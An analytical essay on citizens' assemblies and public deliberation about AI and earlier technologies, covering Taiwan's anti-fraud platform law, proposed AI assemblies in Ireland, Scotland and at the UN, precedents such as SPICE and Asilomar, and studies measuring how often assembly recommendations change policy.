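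The government had strong reasons to act even without the poll. Telephone and internet fraud reached a record of more than 20,000 cases in 2023, according to *政府防制電信網路詐欺之對策與檢討*, an inquiry by the Control Yuan, the state's watchdog. A 2023 law already required platforms to check the identity of people who advertise investments. By October 2023, platforms also had to remove fraudulent investment advertisements within 24 hours of a police notice or pay NT$120,000 each time (Taipei Times, 2023).

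These rules didn't stop the advertisements. Between June 2023 and mid-March 2024 the police had platforms take down 76,018 of them, but identical ones kept coming back. The National Police Agency reported this on 18 March 2024 in *財經名人遭冒名詐騙 提醒民眾慎防投資詐騙廣告* (2024), and added that the Cabinet had therefore already called ministries together to draft a law on platforms. The poll took place five days later, so it can't have caused the decision to legislate.

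The digital ministry was also under pressure from legislators, who complained that it had no visible role in fighting fraud and demanded a progress report every quarter. They cited an online poll in which 81 per cent of respondents were dissatisfied with the ministry (Ministry of Digital Affairs' *針對堵詐、阻詐成效（第一季）書面報告* (2024)). The ministry therefore had good reason to want tough rules and to show that the public wanted them too.

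The poll could still have influenced the law's contents. The most important change extended identity checks from investment advertisers to all advertisers, but a Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2025) offers another explanation for it. According to internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Taiwanese regulators asked the company to verify financial advertisers and agreed to give it more time. When Meta still hadn't satisfied them months later, they demanded checks on all advertisers, with a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profits in Taiwan, and it complied. The Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【易生誤解】網傳影片「臉書推動實名制,6月可能無法使用了」?* (2024) supports part of this account, reporting that checks on investment advertisers were due to start in June 2024 but that Facebook had asked for time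 to build the system.

The Reuters story is limited evidence, because regulators negotiating with a company would have little reason to mention a citizens' poll. But unlike the poll's questions, it explains why the rule became broader. For the threshold that decides which platforms the act covers, officials cite Britain's Online Safety Act (Ministry of Digital Affairs' *一定規模之網路廣告平臺計算基準*).

If the deliberation influenced any part of the bill, it was most likely the clause on deepfakes. Around nine in ten participants wanted platforms to label AI-generated content. The Cabinet approved its bill less than seven weeks later, with Tang at the news conference (Chin, *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams*). If the draft from before 23 March had no deepfake clause, Tang's claim could be partly right.

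The poll may also have helped the bill pass by giving ministers evidence of public support, though they already had plenty. On the day the bills went to the legislature, a woman wrote on Facebook that Taiwan was "a scammer's heaven" after her 76-year-old father lost a house worth NT$30 million (about $920,000). The Taipei Times (2024) reported that her post set off a wide public discussion.

The poll led more directly to a meeting on 17 April 2024, at which the ministry discussed the public's concerns with Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed that AI should be trustworthy, accurate and secure, which required nothing of them. The Ministry of Digital Affairs reported that Meta and OpenAI also preliminarily agreed to submit language models to a new government evaluation centre. The centre had opened three months before the poll, so the ministry would presumably have asked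 them even without the poll.

The law seems to have worked, whatever led to it. The ministry told Reuters that investment scams in advertisements fell by 96 per cent over about a year and impersonation by 94 per cent, though it had also introduced an AI scanner and a reporting portal. In Meta's own tests, the immediate effect of identity checks was no more than 29 per cent in the markets that required them. The tests also showed that Meta's system sent the blocked advertisements to users in other countries instead. Those users had no part in Taiwan's deliberation, and a national assembly would not normally hear from them.

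### Doubts about Taiwan's digital democracy

Much of Taiwan's reputation comes from vTaiwan, an earlier online process in which citizens, officials and companies used Polis to discuss new laws. Three years after vTaiwan's launch, MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* reported that the process had helped resolve deadlocks, such as one over online alcohol sales. But the government didn't have to heed the results, and by then it had used vTaiwan for only a couple of dozen bills.

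Later accounts are more critical. An article by Nick Aspinwall, included in the think tank RAND's reading list *Enhancing Democracy with AI*, calls the attempt to digitise Taiwan's democracy "a huge flop". Beth Noveck, an American scholar who supports this kind of participation, wrote in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* that the criticism confirmed what she had long feared. She quotes Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create vTaiwan, as saying that nobody had used it for a major decision since 2018. He said legislators didn't take it seriously because the government didn't have to adopt its recommendations. Volunteers now run vTaiwan without direct government support, according to People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*.

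The alignment assemblies are a separate programme run by a ministry, which gives them better access to power than vTaiwan has today. But they have the weakness Hsu identified. After the 2024 poll, the ministry promised only that participants' views would be "important references" for AI policy. Tang has since said that the ministry now holds an assembly for every category of AI risk and includes the people that kind of system harms. If so, the most useful thing the ministry could publish is a list of what each assembly asked for and what officials did about it.

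### Calls for an assembly in Ireland and Britain

Ireland has used citizens' assemblies on major national questions before, and members of its parliament want one on AI. In December 2025 the parliamentary committee on AI published 85 recommendations, including one for a citizens' assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology (SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025)). The committee repeated the call in its second report on 9 June 2026, and its vice-chair, James Geoghegan of Fine Gael, one of the governing parties, was still telling the government that it "must" set up the assembly.

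The delay matters because the committee has already recommended a direction without waiting for the public. Its first report proposed a national AI office by August 2026, a register of AI risks and compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems in public services. If the government accepts these first, an assembly will have less to decide. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Geoghegan also takes it for granted that AI will transform every sector of the economy. He says the assembly should consider how the country deals with this, which members could do without discussing which changes they want.

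In spring 2026, the University of Edinburgh held a one-day "stakeholder assembly" for 99 participants, mostly from central and local government, the health service, finance, universities and civil society, with some members of the wider public. Such a group knows how institutions work, but it doesn't represent the population as a group drawn by lot might. In its report, the assembly asked the UK government for a standing citizens' assembly on AI, with permanent funding and a continuing role in decisions. Because a standing assembly would already exist, it could respond when a laboratory needed quick advice on a training run.

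The participants started by working through the Scottish and UK governments' existing AI ambitions rather than setting out their own. Some of their proposals are still quite specific. Private companies would get access to Scottish health data only if they met a legal test of public benefit, and developers of new commercial data centres would set up a trust for the local community.

Another recommendation is long-term funding for the national supercomputer, which the University of Edinburgh hosts. Oliver Escobar, who designed the event, is the university's professor of public policy and democratic innovation, so the call for a standing assembly also fits his field. Neither fact makes the recommendations wrong, but a government could reasonably ask whether an event hosted by another institution would have produced the same ones. The university's announcement, *Citizens’ assembly key to giving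 public a voice on AI*, mentions no promise from either government to reply.

### A citizens' track at the United Nations

Governments and other organisations met in Geneva in July 2026 to discuss AI at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI wants to make global citizen deliberation central to such talks. It also wants local community assemblies, so that people can inform the decisions about AI that affect them. About 30 organisations support the campaign, including the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute and groups from India, Uganda and Latin America.

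The campaigners launched a white paper and held events around the Geneva meeting. On 31 July they published recommendations for the next Dialogue, with practical steps to "support and facilitate" a citizens' track. This suggests that they did not get all they wanted from the Geneva meeting. By September they were running workshops online and in the United States to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

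Starting with local assemblies is cheaper than convening the global one that Landemore and Tang propose, and it doesn't need permission from the US or Chinese government. But someone would have to combine results from many meetings held under different conditions, and whoever did so would have as much influence as the staff who group ideas in a single assembly. The governments in the Dialogue could also ignore the outcome.

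### Who asked, what was open and who had to answer

These processes differ most in their distance from an actual decision:

| Process | Who organised or called for it | What deliberators could still affect | Reply owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's workshops, 2023 | Digital ministry | A wide range of policy, with no particular decision pending | No effect guaranteed |
| Taiwan's poll, 2024 | Digital ministry | The contents of a law that the Cabinet was already preparing | Views to serve as "important references" |
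| Irish assembly (proposed) | Parliamentary committee | Whatever the government has not settled by then | For the government to define |
| Edinburgh assembly, 2026 | University | How two governments pursue existing ambitions | None announced |
| UN citizens' track (proposed) | Civil-society campaign | The agenda of future talks | None binding on governments |

Taiwan's workshops had the broadest discussion but were the furthest from a decision, while the poll closest to a decision had the narrowest agenda. This is partly unavoidable, because officials about to draft a law need answers about its clauses, and by then it is late to ask what kind of future people want. But a ministry can hold the broad discussion early and come back with specific questions once it has a draft.

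In the Taiwanese ministry's deliberation in March 2024, 447 participants discussed how platforms should use AI to "enhance" information integrity standards. The ministry could instead have asked them whether platforms, which already had to check people who advertised investments, should have to check everyone else too. That decision still had to be made. Participants could have weighed the cost to small businesses against the losses from fraud, and the ministry could have recorded its own preference beforehand.

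## Earlier technologies discussed before research went ahead

In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, had £15 million for nanotechnology in medicine, meaning materials and devices engineered at the scale of molecules. Before deciding which uses to support first, it asked people for their views. Taiwan's ministry could have done much the same in 2024. Other funders and scientists have deliberated about cooling the climate, visiting an asteroid and altering genes while they could still change their plans.

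### Choosing what to fund in nanomedicine

Britain had already held several public discussions of nanotechnology. In 2005, a citizens' jury in Halifax spent eight evenings discussing many possible uses. Richard Jones, a physicist who advised the EPSRC, writes in *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*, on his blog Soft Machines, that the purpose of such events was sometimes unclear and that the organisations that might have benefited weren't always equipped to use the results.

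The EPSRC tied its own discussion of medical nanotechnology to a call for proposals. It first consulted academics, doctors and industry, and drew up six areas that the call could fund. In spring 2008, 22 people in each of four cities (London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea) met twice to discuss these areas with scientists and social scientists. Participants strongly supported the technology and thought that too much caution could hold it back, but they worried about who would gain from public spending. Above all, they preferred technologies that would give people more control over their health.

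Members of the public ranked early diagnosis first and better-targeted drugs second, according to Soft Machines' *Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine* (2008). They had the most misgivings about "theranostics", devices that diagnose a condition and treat it automatically. A team of about a dozen experts then made the final recommendation, and in June the EPSRC invited proposals in the public's top two areas.

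The EPSRC could easily have chosen the public's top two areas, drug delivery and rapid diagnosis, without asking the public. Experts picking two of the six areas at random would have chosen that pair only one time in 15, but experts don't choose at random. In Soft Machines' *Grand challenges for UK nanotechnology*, written before the workshops, Jones had already given both as examples of what the call might cover.

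Theranostics dropped out as an option after the public objected to it, which is better evidence of influence. Jones told Corbyn (2008), in *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public*, that scientists were "really excited" by the idea, while the public thought it gave too much control to a gadget. He denied that the public alone had decided, but said the workshops had given the EPSRC something to think about that "was not obvious".

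The headline on Corbyn's article was exaggerated. Liam Blackwell, who managed nanotechnology at the EPSRC, replied that the council had only set priorities for one call and would still consider proposals in every area of nanotechnology. He also said that applicants and reviewers would be told about the participants' hopes and concerns. The public therefore probably influenced how the EPSRC spent £15 million, without closing off a field of research. Jones sat on the dialogue's steering committee, so his account isn't independent.

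### A balloon that never flew

The EPSRC and two other research councils used a different method for SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a project on whether reflective particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth. The researchers planned to pump about 150 litres of water through a hose to a balloon tethered at a height of one kilometre, to learn how a system 20 kilometres high might behave. The water posed almost no danger, but the test would have been Britain's first field trial of a climate-engineering technology.

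The councils funded the project in 2010 and held back the money for the test until it had passed a "stage gate", a review that a project must clear before it can continue. Owen (2014), who helped design the review, explains that it drew on responsible innovation. The panel consisted of two social scientists, an atmospheric scientist, an aerospace engineer and an adviser to an environmental group. It judged the test on five criteria:

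| What the SPICE team had to show | Panel's verdict, June 2011 |
|---|---|
| The test was safe and its main risks acceptable | Passed |
| The test complied with regulations | Passed |
| The team could explain the project's purpose clearly to outsiders | More work needed |
| The team had described possible future uses and effects, and would keep reviewing them | More work needed |
| The team had ways to find out what the public and interested groups thought | More work needed |

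*Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) describes workshops in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham where 32 members of the public spent a day and a half learning about ways to respond to climate change and questioning a member of the SPICE team. Participants worried that reflective particles would leave the cause of climate change untouched and might harm countries that had never agreed to their use. Very few were comfortable with using the technology, but almost all were willing to let the test go ahead if it was safe and the researchers were open about it.

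The councils postponed the test on 26 September 2011. The same day, they received a letter from more than 50 campaign groups, who called the test a dangerous distraction from cutting emissions. The team cancelled it in May 2012.

A patent is another explanation for the cancellation, besides the review. According to Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*, the engineer Peter Davidson and two Cambridge engineers, Hugh Hunt and Chris Burgoyne, had applied for a patent on the balloon-and-hose system before anyone proposed SPICE. Davidson had also been a mentor at the event where the councils chose SPICE, and two of the named inventors joined the project. Pidgeon and colleagues attribute the cancellation mainly to the patent, and Cressey, in *Canceled*, also puts it first among the reasons.

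In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012), Matt Watson, who led SPICE, gave three reasons for the decision. There were no international rules for such research, the patent had caused many of the team "significant discomfort", and further deliberation would take too long. Hunt said the team was tired of waiting for the EPSRC's approval.

The three criteria that the team had not yet met were reason enough for the funders to postpone the trial in September. The patent is a poor explanation. Owen writes that Watson learned of it only after the postponement, while the team was working on the panel's remaining demands. According to The Conversation's *Geoengineering trial cancelled*, the funders had known of the potential conflict of interest since before they awarded the grant, so they weren't reacting to a new discovery. The panel gave its verdict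 three months before the campaigners' letter, so the letter can't have influenced it, though public criticism may have made the councils more cautious.

By May 2012 the effects of the review and the patent were harder to separate. Watson said that any further delay would amount to cancellation, because the results would arrive too late to help the rest of the project. The patent gave the team another strong reason to stop, but without the review they could probably have flown the balloon before Watson knew about the patent. The review therefore very likely caused the delay, and the delay and the patent together probably caused the cancellation.

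Almost everyone in the workshops would have allowed the test, so the workshops were not the reason it was held back. But the participants' questions did affect the review. The panel asked the team to use them when planning how to inform people living near the site, and to keep assessing the ethical and social issues.

The review was also narrow, because the councils told the panel at the outset that it could not discuss whether they should have funded SPICE. Owen thinks the process would have been better and more legitimate if it had begun in 2009 and 2010, when the councils were deciding what kind of climate engineering to study. The review stopped one test, but the computer modelling and laboratory work continued, and the direction of the research did not change.

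Later discussions suggest that a broader question might have drawn a less favourable answer than one about only a balloon and some water. Macnaghten (2023), in *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body*, describes seven groups that considered the kind of world climate engineering could create. Participants doubted that democracies could control it and that anyone would know its effects before using it. According to Owen, they became more sceptical as they learned more, including those who had at first accepted it conditionally.

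### Two ways to visit an asteroid

In 2014 NASA was choosing between two designs for a robotic mission that would bring asteroid material close enough for astronauts to visit. One design would capture a whole asteroid about ten metres across, and the other would pick up a boulder from a larger asteroid. NASA asked ECAST, a network of universities, science museums and policy organisations, to find out what citizens thought.

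That November, more than 250 people aged 18 to 82 took part in day-long forums in Phoenix and Boston or a week-long discussion online, according to CSPO's *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative*. The organisers chose participants for the city forums who roughly resembled the American population (Brookings' *NASA considers public values in its Asteroid Initiative*). Participants compared the two missions and also discussed how to find and deflect dangerous asteroids and how to reach Mars. They weighed the cost, schedule and risk of going to Mars, and preferred to send people into orbit around the planet before anyone tried to land.

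Participants favoured the boulder by a wide margin, and NASA chose it in early 2015. ASU News' *ASU-led partnership engages citizens in NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (2015) reports that managers saw preliminary results before they decided. Only those results could have affected the choice, because the full analysis, *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015), is dated August 2015.

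NASA's choice matched the public's, and NASA received the forum results in time to use them. But with only two options, the two would agree half the time by chance. NASA also had engineering reasons to choose the boulder mission, because it offered several targets and would test more of the technology needed for Mars. Managers considered this worth about an extra $100 million. The forums may have made them more comfortable with the choice, but there is no evidence that they would have chosen differently without them. The mission never flew because the Trump administration ended its funding in 2017.

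### Scientists deciding for themselves at Asilomar

The most famous precedent, the discussion of genetic engineering in the 1970s, involved almost no members of the public. By 1974 biologists could join DNA from different species and insert it into bacteria. They hoped to learn how genes work and to make new medicines, but feared that bacteria carrying genes from cancer viruses or genes for antibiotic resistance might escape and infect people. The biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments until they had discussed the dangers.

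In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether paused experiments with recombinant DNA should resume and under what conditions. Most were molecular biologists, and a few lawyers and a group of journalists also attended. After three and a half days, they agreed that a few experiments should wait but most could go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated risk, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

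The conference quickly led to a decision. An advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, first met the day after the conference ended. The NIH issued rules based on the Asilomar scheme in June 1976.

Asilomar probably influenced what those rules contained, but the NIH might have written rules without the conference, because it had already set up the committee at the request of Berg's group. The scientists' voluntary pause is stronger evidence that discussion changed behaviour, since no law required them to stop.

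The people at Asilomar were also judging their own work, and most wanted to resume it. The organisers kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda so the meeting could focus on laboratory safety. Senator Edward Kennedy complained a few months later that the scientists had been making public policy in private.

When Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents who were not experts in the field. After hearing from scientists on both sides for months, the board let the work go ahead under rules somewhat stricter than the NIH's. The board reached much the same conclusion as the specialists, which suggests that Asilomar could have included people like its members without blocking the research.

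### GM Nation

Britain's debate on genetically modified (GM) crops in the summer of 2003 was far larger than any of these exercises but had less visible effect. The government paid for the debate, called GM Nation?, and an independent board ran it while ministers considered whether to allow commercial growing. Supporters hoped for better harvests and less spraying, while opponents feared harm to wildlife and health, and too much power for seed companies. The organisers counted about 675 meetings and received some 37,000 questionnaires. More than half of the respondents said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain.

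Anyone could attend a meeting or send in a form, so people with strong views probably had more than their share of influence. The organisers therefore also brought together 77 people who had not been involved, in small groups that met twice. Their opinions were less fixed at the start, but their concerns grew as they learned more.

In March 2004 ministers rejected a general ban. They approved one type of maize, with conditions, and opposed growing GM beet and oilseed rape the way they had been grown in field trials, because the trials had shown harm to wildlife. Bayer, the company behind the maize, withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. Britain ended up with no commercial GM crops, as most respondents had wanted, but more because of the field trials and Bayer's decision than because of the debate.

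The debate was badly timed. The trial results, which were the evidence that mattered most to ministers, appeared a few weeks after its final report, so participants couldn't discuss them. Companies had also chosen which crops to develop many years earlier. British people could refuse a crop that tolerated weedkiller, but it was too late to ask for a different one. European law also prevented Britain from banning a crop simply because people disliked it. The Open University notes that some people saw the debate as a way to close down the argument.

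### What AI companies would have to add

The EPSRC, NASA and the NIH each controlled a budget, had not yet decided what to do, and could act on the results of the discussions within weeks or months. The councils behind SPICE had already chosen the project but still controlled the money for the test. In GM Nation, ministers had to wait for the trials, comply with European law and deal with companies that made their own decisions. These cases are well known partly because most of them had some effect, so they don't show how often discussions held under the same conditions influence decisions.

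Managers at a private AI company can also turn a discussion into a budget decision, sometimes with even fewer approvals than a funder needs. Anthropic's managers, for example, could delay a training run without asking Parliament or a grant committee. But outsiders seldom know that a company is about to make such a decision, and they usually can't withhold the money if they dislike it.

A company could remove part of this difficulty by adopting a stage gate. It would announce a planned training run and withhold most of the computing power until a panel that included outsiders had judged the plan against published criteria. As with SPICE, some criteria would cover immediate safety and others the model's purpose and where the work might lead. The company could keep the final decision, as the research councils did, but it would have to publish the panel's verdict. Otherwise it could ignore a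 negative verdict without anyone finding out.

Time would be a bigger problem for an AI company. Eleven months passed between the SPICE panel's verdict and the cancellation, which is far too long for one in a close race. The research councils had no competitor planning a similar launch. The EPSRC moved much faster, publishing its call within months of the workshops, but experts had already narrowed the choice to six areas. An AI company could likewise keep a short list of options ready.

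The NIH rules that followed the Asilomar conference applied only to institutions that took NIH funds. Biotechnology companies mostly followed them voluntarily, and Congress considered extending them to private research but never passed a law. Universities did most of the research at the time and depended on federal grants, so the lack of binding rules for private research mattered less than it would in AI.

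Governments that invest in AI companies could still demand a review before paying each instalment, as the councils did with SPICE. This would work best on projects that need public money, such as the hospital trials that UKRI might fund. It would give a government much less control over the largest companies, which could refuse the conditions and raise money elsewhere.

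## How often assembly recommendations change policy

Researchers have to follow every recommendation, including forgotten ones, to find out how often deliberation changes decisions. Few assemblies have dealt with AI, so the best evidence comes from climate policy and from local government in Spain.

### Counting matches and tracing influence

Most researchers have counted how many recommendations match later policy, and the figures are often high. *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (Pfeffer, 2026) cites a 2020 OECD report which found that in 76 per cent of 55 deliberative processes, authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations. Tracing influence is harder, because researchers have to establish what officials would have done without the assembly.

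A climate assembly in Berlin shows how much estimates of an assembly's influence can differ. In spring 2022, 100 residents wrote 47 proposals for the city-state's government, which later said it had taken up 43 of them (91 per cent), 31 fully and 12 in part. Pfeffer's team checked whether each proposal was new and whether policy had then moved in the direction it called for. For proposals that met both conditions, they worked out what the government would have decided without the assembly and compared that with its actual decision. They found that two proposals (4 per cent) had made a difference on their own. Two more had contributed alongside other causes, and the evidence on another four was too uncertain to classify. Counting all eight would bring the share to 17 per cent.

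A policy can match an assembly's recommendation without having been influenced by it. The assembly asked Berlin to renovate the buildings in greatest need first, and the government later adopted that priority. But it would probably have done so anyway, because "worst first" was already an established idea, which federal funding schemes adopted shortly afterwards and the European Union was planning to adopt. The assembly also wanted an inner city free of carbon emissions from transport by 2030. The government had already accepted the goal but had only vague plans, and an insider confirmed that the proposal led to concrete steps and a timetable. The researchers counted this as influence, although the government refused to commit to 2030.

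To judge such cases, they asked how likely each piece of evidence would be if the proposal had influenced the decision, and how likely if it hadn't. Suppose, for illustration, that one proposal in ten has influence, and that ministers praise 90 per cent of the influential proposals and 80 per cent of the others. A minister's praise then raises the probability that a proposal had influence only from 10 to 11 per cent. If well-informed officials report influence for 60 per cent of the influential proposals and 5 per cent of the others, such a report raises the probability from 10 to 57 per cent.

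Tracing can miss real influence. In Berlin, the team received only nine responses from experts, covering 27 of the 47 proposals. The team also usually recorded "no impact" when policy had changed but nobody confirmed the cause. The method has trouble with decisions that have several causes, too. If an assembly and a protest movement make the same demand, and either would have been enough, the decision would have been the same without the assembly, even though the assembly helped. The true figure for Berlin may therefore be somewhat above 4 per cent, but it is very unlikely to be near 91 per cent.

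### The French climate convention

The best-known climate assembly is the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate. President Emmanuel Macron set it up after the yellow-vest protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 people worked out how to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Macron promised to put their proposals "without filter" to a referendum or parliament, or to carry them out directly.

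France's Citizens' Climate Convention produced 149 proposals. According to Griessler and Stack's *Machen BürgerInnenräte einen Unterschied?* (2025), Macron rejected three: a constitutional amendment on ecocide, a tax on company dividends to pay for climate protection, and a speed limit on motorways. He committed to the other 146, according to the IEA's *Citizen’s Climate Convention in France*. The government then drafted a climate law based on the proposals, and the law passed in August 2021.

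In *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) found that the authorities implemented 20 per cent of the convention's recommendations as written and another 51 per cent in modified form. This is far more than most people assumed, but far less than Macron had promised. The government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed proposals. Several recommendations were new to the political debate, which suggests that the convention did more than repeat existing plans.

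A recommendation counted as "modified" may have been changed substantially. For example, the convention wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in under four hours. The government lowered the limit to two and a half hours, so the ban affected only a few routes.

Pfeffer's team traced the same convention and concluded that 48 recommendations, or 33 per cent, had changed a decision. This share isn't directly comparable with the 71 per cent that the authorities implemented at least in part, because Pfeffer's team looked at decisions and not at whether anyone carried them out. Still, measures that France would have taken anyway probably account for much of the gap.

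One of the 48 recommendations concerned building on undeveloped land. The resulting law requires France to halve the rate of such building compared with the previous ten years, and to reduce it to net zero by 2050. One insider said the recommendation had turned a long-lost battle between ministries into a victory, and another said it had moved the debate "forward by ten years".

### Six assemblies compared

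France was the exception. The team traced 488 recommendations from six assemblies, using 410 documents and testimony from 76 experts, many of them officials who had worked on the government's response.

| Assembly | Who initiated or commissioned it | Recommendations that changed a decision |
|---|---|---:|
| France, 2019–20 | President and government | 48 (33%) |
| Berlin, 2022 | Citizens' initiative and city government | 2 (4%) |
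| Austria, 2022 | Citizens' petition and government | 1 (1%) |
| Germany, 2021 | Civil society | 0 |
| Scotland, 2020–21 | Parliament and government | 0 |
| United Kingdom, 2020 | Parliament | 0 |

In total, 51 recommendations, or about 10 per cent, influenced policy. The team could not classify another 62, so the share could be as high as about 23 per cent. Outside France, three of roughly 340 recommendations had influence. An earlier summary, Pfeffer and Newig's *Citizens’ Assemblies Can Lead to More Ambitious Climate Policy Decisions*, reported influence in only two assemblies, but the finished study adds the single Austrian case.

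In all six countries and cities, assembly members asked for more than their governments were doing. Of the recommendations, 328 (67 per cent) went further than existing policy and only one clearly fell short of it, a German proposal to reject carbon capture and storage. But the organisers had asked for solutions to climate change, so members had little reason to propose doing less, and they could leave out measures they disliked, as the French convention did with a carbon tax. A Finnish citizens' jury, which judged the government's proposals instead of writing its own, reportedly produced less ambitious results.

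Recommendations that had influence mostly helped existing plans. In 29 cases they added something substantial to a plan, and in 29 they encouraged officials or sped up their work. In eight cases they introduced an idea that policymakers hadn't seriously considered, and in seven they broke a political deadlock. One recommendation could do several of these things. The researchers found no case in which any of the six assemblies stopped a government's plan or reversed its position, so an AI assembly that tried to block a project would have no precedent among them.

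People close to an assembly can easily overestimate its effects. One person whom Griessler and Stack interviewed called the German assembly something like an "80 per cent success" because the new government's coalition agreement largely matched its recommendations, but tracing revealed no influence. The same interviews show how politicians could use the assembly without changing their minds. The Greens said its ambitious goals confirmed their own, the Social Democrats stressed its demands for fairness, and the Free Democrats stressed the need not to spend too much.

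### What was different about France

France had several advantages. Macron had the power to keep most of what he promised. Assembly members were asked to draft legislation, and lawyers helped them write proposals that parliament could adopt. Macron told his government to base a new law on their proposals, and journalists, campaigners and opposition parties watched what happened to them. Pfeffer and Newig also list multiple follow-up meetings as a condition that helped.

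Other assemblies had some of these advantages and achieved little. Scottish ministers had to respond to their assembly and did so in detail, but none of its recommendations changed a decision. The Berlin government promised to answer every proposal with reasons, but when the proposals arrived, officials were already well into revising the city's climate plan and many other groups were also advising them. A duty to reply makes it easier to see what a government has rejected, but it doesn't seem to be enough to change its decisions.

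We can't tell which of the French conditions mattered most, because they all occurred together in one country. Some may also have reflected political will rather than given the assembly its influence. After months of protest, Macron needed to show that he was listening, and a president in that position is more likely both to make a bold promise and to act on the assembly's recommendations. Another leader could make the same promise without having the same reason to keep it.

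The promise also led to disappointment. By Pfeffer's measure, the French convention had far more influence than the other five, yet much of the public considered it a failure because the government had weakened or rejected so many of its proposals. Public anger over this helped push some of the measures through. A smaller promise might have disappointed fewer people but also changed less policy.

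### Why cheap proposals do well

Governments are often accused of "cherry-picking", or adopting only the recommendations that suit them. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017) tested this accusation on 571 proposals from 39 local processes in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid between 2007 and 2011. The processes included participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend part of a council's money, as well as advisory councils and planning exercises. Few resembled a citizens' assembly, but local councils still had to decide which proposals to accept, as governments do after an assembly.

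They fully implemented 35 per cent of the proposals, and partly implemented or rejected about 31 per cent each. The researchers then estimated how various features affected a proposal's chances:

| Feature | Chance of full implementation with it | Chance without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full support from governing politicians and responsible officials | 46% | 17% |
| A challenge to the council's existing practice | 26% | 42% |
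| Origin in a participatory budget | 51% | 30% |

Expensive proposals were about 20 percentage points more likely to be rejected than cheap ones. The town's size and wealth made no detectable difference, though the sample of 25 towns may have been too small to show a modest effect.

Font and colleagues counted the proposals that matched policy, but they think many of these would have gone ahead without any public involvement. They may also have missed some of the worst processes because those left no records.

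A council may reject a proposal in good faith because the proposal is illegal or would cost more than it is worth. But a council can also adopt ten easy proposals, reject the one that would have changed its priorities, and announce that it has accepted ten out of eleven. Participatory budgets make this harder to do because the council sets money aside before it knows what residents will choose, and residents often help oversee the spending.

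### Planning for politicians' motives

Politicians usually have motives for convening an assembly beyond learning what people think. In Ireland, they used one to address abortion law, which many of them agreed needed reform but were afraid to take up. In Berlin, a Green minister used the climate assembly to put pressure on coalition partners. Pfeffer and Newig, in *Political embedding of climate assemblies*, argue that organisers should expect such motives and make use of them, because an assembly that no politician finds useful will probably be ignored.

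Pfeffer and Newig want organisers to work out what the government, its opponents and interest groups each hope to gain before deciding who commissions the assembly, whose perspectives to include, how to frame the task and how much publicity to seek. For instance, wide publicity may force an inactive government to respond, but it could frighten a government that wants to act and fears a backlash. These conclusions come from a thought experiment with four political situations, so they are hypotheses to test on real assemblies.

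This approach could easily become manipulation. Pfeffer and Newig accept political use of an assembly but oppose steering its deliberations to an illegitimate degree, and they write openly from the perspective of people who want stronger climate policy. Choosing the speakers or the framing to get a particular result might tell members what to think, whereas choosing a powerful commissioner doesn't. CAST's *Using citizens’ assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025) notes that policymakers often decide an assembly's format and focus, both of which affect the outcome. It would be safer for organisers to limit political strategy to the sponsor, timing and follow-up, and to leave the evidence and the wording of the question to people with no stake in the answer.

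### Effects beyond policy

An assembly can be worthwhile even if it changes no policy. People Powered's *Impacts of Citizens’ Assemblies* draws 19 findings from 66 studies in 24 countries. Members reliably gain knowledge, skills and confidence that they can take part in politics. People who only hear about an assembly may come to trust the government and their fellow citizens more, and legislators may take a broader view.

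People Powered, which promotes participatory democracy, wrote the review partly to help readers "advocate for" assemblies. Each finding rests on at least three studies, but that minimum doesn't show how many other studies found no effect. The claims about assembly members are the most believable, since members spend days studying a subject and discussing it with strangers.

The effects on everyone else are more doubtful. In survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans and a further sample in Germany, Pfeffer and two colleagues tested whether endorsements increased support for a carbon tax. When the tax would cost households about $50 a month, an assembly's endorsement raised support, but no more than an endorsement from the government or an environmental group. Scientists were more persuasive. A government that mainly wants to win people over could therefore do without an assembly, which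 in France cost at least €4.5 million.

Trust also depends on whether politicians honour an assembly's recommendations. Pfeffer cites experimental research in which trust rose when they did and fell when they didn't. A sponsor who expects to ignore the recommendations can't count on gaining trust just by asking for them.

### From climate ministries to AI companies

Decision-makers prefer recommendations that cost little to carry out and fit their plans, and this is the finding most likely to apply to AI. Companies have the same reasons as Spanish councils for this preference, and they also want to avoid losing revenue. In response to the public input it collected, OpenAI clarified one rule and left a stricter one in place, which fits this pattern.

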